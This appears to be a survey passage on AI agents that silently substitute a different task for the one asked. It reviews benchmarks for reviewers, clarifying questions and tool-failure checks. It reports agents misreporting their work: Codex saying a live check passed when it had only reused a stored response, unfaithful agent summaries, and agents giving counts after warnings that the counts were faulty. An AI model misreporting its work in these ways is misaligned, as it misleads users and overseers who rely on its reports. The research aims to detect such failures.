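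Some of these failures are coding errors rather than misreadings. Richter and Papadakis counted a task whenever all ten programs behaved alike and failed the original tests, which also happens if a model makes the same coding error ten times. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the rate was between 18% and 32% with the original wording and hardly changed when the wording was vaguer, so the difficulty of the problems probably explains most of those failures. On MBPP, the same models did much worse when the wording was flawed, so misreading is the more likely cause there.

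Taking more samples helps only if the model would sometimes produce another reading. If a reading has a chance r of appearing in each sample, then k independent samples all miss it with probability:

(1 − r)ᵏ

If a reading has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the chance is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to reduce the probability of missing it to 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for a single answer to each. If the model never produces the user's reading, no number of samples will reveal it.

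Disagreement between samples can also draw attention to the wrong point. In simulated conversations, a model wrote a clarifying question whenever its sampled programs differed. If two programs shared the same basic misreading of the task but treated an empty list differently, the question was about the empty list, and after it was answered the programs agreed but still contained the misreading.

### Working back from the answer to the question

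Another approach starts from the finished answer. A second model reads it and writes the question that it seems to answer, and a program compares this question with the user's. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has an answer-relevance score of this kind. The model writes n questions from the answer, and the score is their average similarity to the original question q:

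answer relevance = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates similarity as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1.

Such a score should catch a reply that has wandered off the subject. If the manager asked for a percentage and received advice on keeping customers, the reconstructed question would be about something else. The manager's 20% is a much harder case. Here are the original question and two that a model might reconstruct:

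- The manager's question: "What share of the customers who left had complained?"
- From the 20% answer: "What share of the customers who complained had left?"
- From the 40% answer, in slightly different words: "What percentage of departed customers had made a complaint?"

The first two questions contain the same nine words. If the program compared only word counts, the cosine would be 9/9 = 1, a perfect score for the substituted task. The third question also has nine words but shares only four with the manager's, so the correct answer would score 4/9, or 0.44.

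Real embeddings do better than this because they recognise that "departed" and "left" mean much the same, and they take some account of word order. But all three questions are about the same customers, complaints and departures, so any measure of overall similarity will rate them as close. The difference between 40% and 20% comes from the group in the denominator, which is a small part of each sentence. A more useful check would be to have the second model state which group each question divides by. The manager's question divides by the customers who left, and the reconstruction divides by those who complained, so the mismatch is plain.

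Even reconstructing the question from the answer requires a long enough answer. A bare "20%" could answer many different questions, and a model that also sees the manager's question is likely to repeat that question. The reconstruction may also be ambiguous. In Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list, the user wants every repeated number removed entirely. If the program instead keeps one copy of each number, a model reading it could still describe it as "remove duplicates", which matches the user's request word for word.

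### A reviewer that checks the work

A reviewer can compare the work itself with the request, which avoids relying on an agent's summary when so many summaries are unfaithful. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well language models do this job. It has three parts, with 100 examples in each:

- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from the description of a software project. The reviewer has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer settles.
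- **SilentSwap** leaves the description alone but plants five changes in the code. Each makes the program do something other than what the description says, and the project's own tests still pass.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The reviewer sees the session up to that point and has to name the decision that the user should have been able to confirm.

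SilentSwap is the closest to silent task substitution, because the code works, the tests pass and the program does something else.

AI systems drafted much of the material, so the researchers checked the labels. For each planted change, they wrote a test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code, which confirmed that the behaviour had changed. Two people also independently reviewed the reference answers, and they agreed on 92.4% of the removed requirements, 93.6% of the planted changes and 93 of the 100 sessions. The human review mattered particularly in SpecGAP, where reviewers kept the AI's account of how the code handled a removed requirement in only 322 of 484 cases.

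Sun and colleagues tested eight models as reviewers, first with the raw material and then with an aid they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program builds the graph without using a language model. It sorts the code or the session into units of behaviour, such as a request, the action that followed and the response, then links related units and keeps a reference to each source. For code, it also picks out the parts most relevant to the project's description. The table shows the eight models' average score and the best single score, on scales from 0 to 1.

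| What the reviewer had to do | Average, raw material | Average, organised evidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the removed requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 (Kimi K3) |
| Describe the planted changes (SilentSwap) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 (Kimi K3) |
| Locate the changed lines (SilentSwap) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 (GLM-5.3) |
| Name the decision to confirm (FeedbackTrace) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 (GLM-5.3) |

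Organising the evidence helped reviewers find the changed code much more than it helped them explain what the change meant.

To score 1 for describing the planted changes in an example, a reviewer had to get all five right. Four earned 0.5, and three or fewer earned nothing, so Kimi K3's 0.73 is a strong result. However, the researchers told reviewers to name exactly five changes in SilentSwap and told them that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth confirming. Someone checking ordinary work would not have this information. The researchers also allowed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 a little extended reasoning and the other six models none, which may partly explain why those two did so well. All eight might do better with more reasoning.

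A separate test measured false alarms. Each part had 50 examples with something to disclose and 50 without. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 76% of the SilentSwap projects that had planted changes and 12% of those that did not. On the real sessions, it flagged 54% of those that needed a warning and 16% of those that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a warning, but also 84% of those that did not.

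False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a decision the user should know about. At GLM-5.3's detection and false-alarm rates, the reviewer would flag 27 of those 50 and 152 of the other 950. Only about 15% of its warnings would be justified, and a user who kept finding nothing wrong might stop reading them.

Giving reviewers more material would not fix most of their mistakes. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three reviewing models and found that, by one judge's scoring, the models had the relevant evidence in view but missed its significance in 69% to 81% of the failures on code and in all of the failures on real sessions. With raw material, the models also did worse on longer sessions, pointing to the right evidence in 67% of the shortest and 42% of the longest.

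The researchers also built the reviewer into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with it and once without it. One task included a live check of an outside service. Without the reviewer, Codex reported that the check had passed, although the program had only reused a stored response. With the reviewer, Codex noticed this and said that the live connection remained unverified. Because the tasks were adapted from known problems and there were only five pairs of runs, the results show how a review can lead to disclosure but not how often it will.

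A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. In SilentSwap, this is a detailed description of the right behaviour. If the description leaves out what the client wants, work that follows it will still pass. FeedbackTrace gets closer to the client's wishes by using later objections, but it can include only decisions that a user noticed and challenged.

### Rechecking what tools return

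Some substitutions happen in a tool, as when the services in the SilentProbe study dropped a filter and reported success. Nothing in such a response looks wrong, but further queries can expose it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built a system called SilentGuard that sends these queries automatically. Its main check for counts uses a simple identity. For any conditions A and B:

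N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

In the manager's records, 40 customers left after complaining, 60 left without complaining, and 100 left in all, so the identity holds. If the service ignored the complaint filter, it would return 100 for each of the first two queries, and they would add up to 200 instead of 100. SilentGuard repeats the query once in case the fault was temporary, and withholds the number from the agent if the identity fails again. Other checks reject a filter name that the service does not list and confirm that every record in a list meets the conditions.

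To test SilentGuard, the researchers built silent faults into services and had models do counting tasks on them. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs without SilentGuard and in 1.7% with it. For three GPT-5.6 models, the average fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Accuracy on tasks without faults did not drop.

SilentGuard avoids false counts mostly by refusing to answer. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the open models reported that the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is still better for a user who would otherwise act on a false count. The researchers also had the software work out the count by another route, which recovered more correct counts than SilentGuard on six new types of fault but also marked 49 wrong ones as verified.

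Detecting a fault was not enough to make the agents disclose it. When the software only warned the open models that a result had failed the check, they still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of faulty runs. In another version, a second model saw the check's results and flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Telling agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18.2% on average, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%, and only withholding the number worked for every model.

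Checking the identity can miss even faulty tools, because some faults distort all three counts consistently. On the six new fault types, SilentGuard, running without a model, released a wrong count in 24.5% of tasks, compared with 61.1% without SilentGuard. Every wrong count that SilentGuard released came from a fault that kept the identity true.

It also cannot check a filter that the agent never sends. If an agent should limit its search to last year but doesn't, the service may correctly count the customers from every year, and the sums will add up. The manager's 20% also passes the check. Of the 200 customers who complained, 40 left and 160 stayed. Those numbers satisfy the identity because the service correctly answered the queries it received, even though they were for the wrong question.

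## Asking before acting

A model that is unsure what a request means can ask before it starts. In the bike-sharing task, the agent could have learned which column to predict by asking one question. But answering questions takes the user's time, and a model that asks about every detail may save them little work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model's reading of a request is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question. If the model goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the user loses only c. The model should therefore ask when:

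p × L > c

Suppose a misreading would waste 60 minutes of the user's time and a question would take 2 minutes. If the probability of a misreading is 0.3, going ahead wastes 18 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the probability is 0.02, going ahead wastes 1.2 minutes on average, so the model should proceed. The break-even probability is the time a question takes divided by the time a misreading would waste, which is about 3% here. If a misreading would waste only one minute, the model should never ask, because the question would take longer than that.

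A model can often estimate L and c fairly well, but p is harder because it depends on readings the model may not have considered. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 but the model puts it at 0.02. It doesn't ask, and the user loses 18 minutes on average when a question would have taken 2. Sampling several answers won't correct the estimate if every sample has the same wrong reading.

The opposite mistake wastes less time. A model that estimates 0.3 when the true value is 0.02 asks a needless question, which takes the user 0.8 minutes longer than going ahead would have. But that loss recurs with every clear request, and c may rise as users tire of questions and answer them less carefully.

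The rule also assumes that the answer settles the matter. If it does so only with probability s, the model should ask when:

p × s × L > c

With p at 0.3 and s at 0.1, asking a question saves 1.8 minutes on average but takes 2 minutes. So it may be better not to ask a user who is unlikely to be able to answer, even when a misreading is quite likely.

### Noticing that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) and *Ask or Assume* both use reports of real software problems. Like *Ambig-DS*, they remove details from complete tasks to see whether agents ask for them.

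Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot in 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps. One asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Many gaps become apparent only after the agent has started exploring. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% with just the written description.

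Agents asked another model questions, and it gave them the missing information only if a question targeted a gap. The score, Ask-F1, is calculated like a classifier's F1 score, but recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap.

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

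Each cell in the table gives the result for database tasks, then for software tasks. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0%, 67.3% | 5.3%, 2.0% | 14.0%, 23.5% | 55.3%, 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0%, 67.3% | 17.3%, 1.3% | 22.7%, 27.0% | 54.3%, 52.3% |
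| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7%, 84.7% | 35.3%, 5.3% | 59.2%, 36.2% | 35.6%, 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7%, 69.1% | 39.3%, 9.4% | 61.2%, 34.6% | 54.3%, 26.3% |

Pass rates are low partly because a single unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Tasks have 3.8 gaps on average. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve them all about 15% of the time (0.612^3.8). Over three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 40% of the time, close to Claude's 39.3%.

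The researchers chose gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching, so p was close to 1 at every gap and asking was clearly worthwhile. Low recall means that the agents either missed the gaps or noticed them and went ahead anyway, and Trinh and colleagues found both patterns in the failed runs. All four models now have successors.

### From an answer to working software

An agent can also ask a good question and then misunderstand or misuse the answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately. Its 100 tasks were based on freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A simulated client knew the complete requirements, and the agent could ask any number of questions before it started to build.

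When the agent decided it had asked enough, the researchers started two separate runs from the conversation. In one, the agent wrote the software, which succeeded only if it passed every acceptance test. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted (512 across all tasks), with half marks for partial answers. Keeping the runs separate prevented these questions from giving the agent hints about what to build.

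| Model | Tasks passed | Understanding of requirements | Requirements misunderstood and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 7.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 3.5% |
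| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 7.0% |

The last column gives the share of the 512 requirements on which the agent's answer was wrong or empty and its software also failed the tests. In these cases, a misunderstanding is most likely to have ended up in the software. SWE-Clar does not record whether the agent told the client how it had read the requirement, so the column does not show how many of these cases were silent substitutions.

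To measure how much the questions helped, the researchers also ran two of the models without a client, and with the complete requirements from the start. Each cell gives the share of tasks passed, then the score for understanding.

| Model | No client | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6%, 41.4% | 49%, 71.8% | 75%, 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5%, 35.1% | 39%, 73.2% | 71%, 96.2% |

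Asking recovered 62% of the tasks Luna lost to missing information and 52% of those Flash lost. Much of the remaining loss probably came from questions the agents never asked. The nine models had obtained full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average when they stopped asking, although they could infer some of the rest from the project's files.

Agents sometimes lost information that the client had given them. They gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. An agent could also understand a requirement and still build something else. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed records should cause an error and that a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program turned one kind of malformed input into an empty list before checking it, so the user would have seen an empty result instead of an error.

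Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, also found that having more of the requirements did not guarantee better software. They gave six models vague requests for 480 programs and allowed up to 16 questions on each. GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 69.6%, yet Claude's programs passed slightly more tests (38.2% against 37.2%). On a smaller set of 50 tasks, they supplied every recoverable answer at the start. Four of the six models still did worse than when given one coherent document, perhaps because scattered answers are harder to use.

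SWE-Clar probably overstates how well the agents would do in practice, because it instructs them to clarify important details. Without that instruction, an agent that normally starts work at once might do much worse. The simulated client was also unusually reliable, because another model checked each of its 4,418 replies, which nobody does for a real client. The checker sent 561 replies back for revision, and more than half of those were wrong.

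When there is nobody to ask, agents have to work out the unstated requirements from the project. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong et al., 2026) tested this on 163 real bug fixes and new features. One request was to stop a program from stripping spaces when it imported tab-separated files, and the unstated requirement was that it should still import comma-separated files as before. Across 18 combinations of agent software and model, missed requirements caused 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs to fail, and they were the most common cause of failure for most combinations. Another model labeled the causes, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

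### Users who cannot say what they want

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, ReqClarifyBench, that includes users who give vague answers or change their minds. It has 341 requests for games, small applications and websites. The requests average 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the full document behind each one contains an average of 193 separate requirements. The model can ask questions for up to 20 rounds and then writes its own requirements document.

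Another model plays three types of user, based on records of real programming sessions. Experts answer precisely and keep the same goals. Vague users speak in broad terms and leave details open. The third type revises the requirements during the conversation. The researchers measured the share of questions that clarified at least one requirement, and then scored the document. Each requirement earned 1 if the document covered it, 0 if it was left out and −1 if it was contradicted, so a wrong guess scored lower than an omission. Each cell in the table gives the share of useful questions, then the average document score.

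| Model | Expert | Vague user | User who changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36%, 0.84 | 8%, 0.68 | 15%, 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46%, 0.72 | 15%, 0.50 | 22%, 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 43%, 0.62 | 17%, 0.47 | 20%, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42%, 0.61 | 17%, 0.43 | 22%, 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52%, 0.44 | 26%, 0.31 | 23%, 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50%, 0.42 | 23%, 0.20 | 23%, 0.23 |

All six models did best with experts. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best documents even though it had the lowest share of useful questions. One reason may be that it kept asking vague users questions. It questioned experts for 2 or 3 rounds and vague users for 14 or 15, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped after 2 or 3 with everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it could not ask anything, so it was probably better at inferring what it wasn't told.

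A simulated user answers as readily in the fifteenth round as in the first, but this persistence would burden real people. Only 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions to vague users clarified anything, compared with 36% for the expert. These rates only roughly estimate s, because a useful question does not always get an answer that settles the matter. With 60 minutes at stake and p at 0.3, a question would save about 6.5 minutes with the expert but about 1.4 minutes with a vague user, less than the 2 minutes it takes.

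Even so, asking improved the documents of every model, and the average score rose from 0.21 to 0.49. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, build the software from three different starting points:

| Kind of software | Short request | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
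| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing a document helped even when the model asked no questions, whereas a planning step did not help agents in TiGanEval. The TiGanEval agents had to discover how an existing project worked. In this study, the model started from almost nothing, so writing down plausible features may have been enough to meet some of the hidden requirements. The researchers tested the effect on software with only one model.

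Users may also tire less quickly if a model groups its questions, because it interrupts them less often, though each message takes longer to read. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how many turns of conversation 11 coding models and agents needed to recover details missing from short programming problems. GPT-5-Coder, which tended to put related questions in one message, recovered 95% of the details in an average of 1.5 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in an average of 2.4 turns. It often asked one question, and the need for another became clear only after the user answered.

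The same benchmark suggests that vague words are slightly harder for models than missing details. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when the instructions were clear. Without clarification, it solved about 10% of those that lacked a goal or a constraint, and 6.7% of those in which a vague term replaced a precise one. A model may detect a missing detail more easily than a vague word like "organize", which can seem clear enough.

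### When to ask during a long task

A question loses value as the agent does more work that depends on its guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this using C(t), the share of the work done by time t that depends on the missing information. Since the agent cannot undo that work, an answer at time t is worth at most its initial value multiplied by 1 − C(t). The asking rule then becomes:

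p × L × (1 − C(t)) > c

In the earlier example, an answer at the start saves 18 minutes on average, but an answer after half of the work has been done based on the guess saves at most 9.

To measure the loss, the researchers gave agents the missing information at set points, whether or not they had asked for it. The experiment used four models and 84 incomplete tasks, for more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts on a tool-use benchmark.

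| When the agent learned the missing information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. When the agent learned the goal at 30%, about three-quarters of that benefit was gone. Information about data sources lost its value more gradually, and at 90% it seems to have done harm, though the groups were small enough that chance could explain this. On coding tasks, agents that learned about a missing constraint 90% of the way through solved 68% of the tasks, compared with 56% for agents that never learned of it. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's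 abstract that, after the midpoint, an answer of any kind is worse than none.

Agents left to themselves asked late, if at all. In 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but every task was incomplete, so the 52% rate does not by itself show that it asked too much.

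In SWE-Clar, two models also asked questions while building the software, instead of only beforehand. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Both also understood the requirements less well. SWE-Clar suggests that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers.

In HiL-Bench, agents had to explore before they could notice most gaps. The SWE-Clar agents could also inspect the project's files before they asked anything, so the two results need not conflict. Together, they support exploring first and asking questions before building. This will not catch every gap, because some appear only when the agent runs its program.

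### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained a model using a reward based on their combined score, which falls when the model asks off-target questions. A reward for only finding missing information could teach a model to ask about everything. The trained model, which has 32 billion parameters and is much smaller than the leading ones, resolved more information gaps, asked more precise questions and completed more tasks than before. The improvement carried over between database and software tasks, which suggests the model learned more than a list of questions for one kind of work.

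Precision rose along with recall, so the training did not lead the model to ask many irrelevant questions. However, every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so this does not show how often the trained model would interrupt a user whose request was complete. Testing that requires complete tasks as well, like those in *Ambig-DS*.

Other developers train on examples or use different rewards. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes a coding assistant that decides whether a request is underspecified and then uses a fine-tuned model to write clarifying questions. Its questions were more relevant and helpful than those a model wrote with standard prompting, and users preferred it to ordinary coding assistants. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to train a model to ask questions about software tasks, partly to reduce the burden on users.

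Poor examples can make a model worse at asking questions. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 transcripts of students conducting requirements interviews. The resulting model asked unclear questions, sometimes lost track of the interview and once switched to another language. A version trained on only the 10 best interviews did better, but still not as well as models that were given only instructions. *LLMREI* attributes the poor results mainly to the quality of the interviews, though GPT-3.5 was also older than GPT-4o, the model it was compared with.

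### Models as interviewers

In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) listed 14 mistakes that interviewers make when gathering requirements, including accepting an unclear statement without asking about it, failing to question an unstated assumption and asking a vague question. Several of the 14 lead directly to a misreading. They then looked for these mistakes in interviews about how people choose things such as flats and restaurants. The interviewers were students with at least two years of industry experience and some training in interviewing.

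An analyst examined 30 of their questions. All 30 failed to explore alternatives, 27 could be interpreted in more than one way, and 20 did not follow up on something unclear in the previous answer. These counts include some reasonable choices, since an interviewer cannot follow up on everything at once, but they still suggest that training and experience do not prevent the mistakes.

When researchers asked GPT-4o for a follow-up question without further guidance, raters found no significant difference in relevance, clarity or informativeness between its questions and the human interviewers'. The researchers then told GPT-4o which mistake to avoid and compared its questions with the analyst's. Raters thought GPT-4o had avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs, and they rated its questions more relevant (4.4 against 3.5 out of 5). Nobody put the new questions to the interviewees, so the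 raters judged only the wording.

In that comparison, GPT-4o was told what had gone wrong, and it was less good at identifying mistakes itself. When it classified the same 30 questions, it agreed with the analyst 81% of the time across all 14 mistakes, but only 60% of the time on whether the interviewer had let an unclear statement pass. Chance agreement on that mistake would be about 51%, given how often each of them reported it. The sample is small, but this mistake is the most like the analyst's with the baby swing, and Shen and colleagues found less agreement on it than on any other.

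Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o conduct 33 requirements interviews by text, with students playing the owner of a salon or a ski resort. Its interviews contained about as many common interviewing mistakes as 18 interviews by trained students in an earlier study. The comparison is loose, because the human interviews were spoken and different people rated them. With the better of two prompts, GPT-4o fully elicited 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13%. It missed about a quarter, even though the scenarios were simple and the students had a written description of what they wanted.

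Some of the students did not know how to answer. When GPT-4o asked one how a customer would make a booking, the student replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" and the model proposed a sequence of screens. Such suggestions can help someone who has no clear picture, but Korn and colleagues noticed that they sometimes influenced the direction of the interview. If a client accepts a proposal because they have nothing better in mind, the model may record its own idea as the client's requirement.

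The longer prompt included an instruction to finish with a summary, and the model usually did. But when a student seemed rushed or uninterested, the model tended to end the interview quickly and could leave the summary out. Students who got no summary could not see how the model had interpreted their request.

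## Restating the task and declaring assumptions

A model can state how it has read a request and then carry on, which avoids the delay of asking a clarifying question and waiting for the answer. It may still choose the wrong task, but a user who meant something else can see the mistake and object.

Terry and colleagues call this goal "specification alignment", an idea they first set out in 2023. The user describes an outcome, checks that the system's interpretation matches what they meant, and corrects it until it does. The term covers only the interpretation, not how well the system carries it out. An image generator that produces a photorealistic picture still has poor specification alignment if it leaves out details the user asked for.

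### Before, during or after the work

The model can show how it interpreted a request before, during or after the work. If asked for a TODO app, it could say before starting that it will use JavaScript and HTML and let people add and delete items. It could also say this while it writes the code, or describe the app once it is finished.

Starting work before confirming the task saves time if the model usually reads requests correctly, or if the user can edit the result as easily as the description of the task. Terry and colleagues recommend getting the user's confirmation first when an action is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone. By this standard, a model can state its reading of the manager's question alongside the percentage, because recalculating takes seconds. If it will email the customers who left, it should show the manager the list first.

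### Restatements and worked cases

A restatement helps only if it would come out differently under the wrong reading. Suppose the model is about to divide by the 200 customers who complained instead of the 100 who left. It could describe its work to the manager in several ways:

| What the model writes | Does it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|
| "This is the share of the customers who left who had complained." | No, it repeats the question, whatever the model calculated |
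| "This is the overlap between complaints and departures, as a percentage." | No, it fits both calculations |
| "I took 'last year' to mean the calendar year." | No, it concerns a different choice |
| "I divided by the number of customers who complained." | Yes, if the manager thinks about the denominator |
| "If 10 customers left, 20 complained and 4 did both, this method gives 20%." | Yes, a manager who expects 4 out of 10 will object |

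The worked case is the easiest to check because the manager only needs to know what the answer should be. But the two groups in it must differ in size so that each reading gives a different answer.

The description also has to match what the model did. A model could restate the task correctly and then run the wrong calculation, just as coding agents sometimes report work that is inconsistent with their logs. Terry and colleagues discuss a spreadsheet tool that reduces this risk. A model writes code for the user's request, and a fixed procedure translates the code into plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps, and the tool then generates new code from them. Because the steps come from the code, they describe the task the model performed. For the same reason, a worked case is more trustworthy if the model runs its program on the small numbers.

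### Lists of assumptions

A list of assumptions can cover many choices at once, but only those the model identifies as choices. The user also has to know enough to see that an assumption is wrong.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested two tools that list a model's assumptions and let users edit them. One showed assumptions and code step by step, and the other listed all the assumptions, then a plan, then the code. Each of the 18 participants did two data analysis tasks with each tool and two with an ordinary chat tool. The researchers chose tasks that the model always got wrong without help. For example, when asked for the top products by Nivea, it left out the brand's several sub-brands.

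Participants said the new tools gave them more control and made the results easier to verify. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they declared a task finished when it still contained an error. This happened 13 times with the chat tool, 10 with the full list and 8 with the step-by-step tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few participants, the study could have missed a real benefit. It also does not compare declaring assumptions with hiding them, because the chat tool displayed assumptions too, although users could not edit them. One participant tended to accept these fixed assumptions without question and was more critical of the editable ones. The participants also knew that their job was to find the model's mistakes, so they had more warning than most users get.

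### Plans for approval

A plan lets the user object before the agent acts, so plans suit long or irreversible jobs. The user can catch a substitution if the plan states the choice that matters. The manager would see nothing wrong with "Match complaints to departures, then calculate the percentage" but might object to "divide by the number of complainers". Requiring an agent to plan did not raise its success rate in TiGanEval, but no user saw those plans.

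He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied what happens when users see an agent's plan. They had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking travel. About half could edit the plan, and about half could step in while the agent carried it out.

Three of the six plans were flawed, and many users trusted them anyway. The researchers scored how well users' trust matched the quality of each plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones. One flawed plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to use that plan as written got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made good plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between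 4.3 and 4.8.

Approving a plan also does not protect against a substitution that happens later. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that did not match the user's instructions. The agent reached the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone, and in 22% to 23% when users could correct its actions.

### Tests that the user accepts or rejects

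Programmers can turn worked cases into tests that a computer checks automatically. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, a 2022 paper, introduced TiCoder, a system that uses such tests. As in ClarifyGPT, a language model writes several programs for a request, and the system runs them to see where they differ. TiCoder then shows the user a test instead of a written question. It picks the model-written test that best divides the programs and asks whether the program the user wants should pass it. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and repeats the process if necessary.

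For a test t, let G⁺ be the number of programs that pass and G⁻ the number that fail. The system ranks tests by:

s(t) = min(G⁺, G⁻)/max(G⁺, G⁻)

Suppose six of ten programs divide by the number of customers who left and four divide by the number who complained. In one test, 10 customers left, 20 complained and 4 did both, and the expected answer is 40%. Six programs pass this test and four fail, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test on which all ten programs agree scores 0. Like other methods that compare samples, the ranking therefore doesn't help when every program shares the same misreading.

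The early evaluations used each problem's reference solution in place of a user. On two sets of short Python problems, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* found that the first test shown matched the intended behaviour in 61% and 73% of cases. At least one of the first ten tests matched in 87% and 96% of cases.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each task came with five candidate programs, of which at most one was correct. Participants judged the programs correctly 40% of the time without tests, and 84% of the time when they first accepted or rejected two tests. They also reported less mental effort with the tests. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to read, because their answers had already eliminated one or two bad ones. The participants also had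 a clear description of the right behaviour, which someone with a half-formed idea of what they want would lack.

When participants had to supply a test's expected output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, not significantly more often than without tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer wrote 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test.

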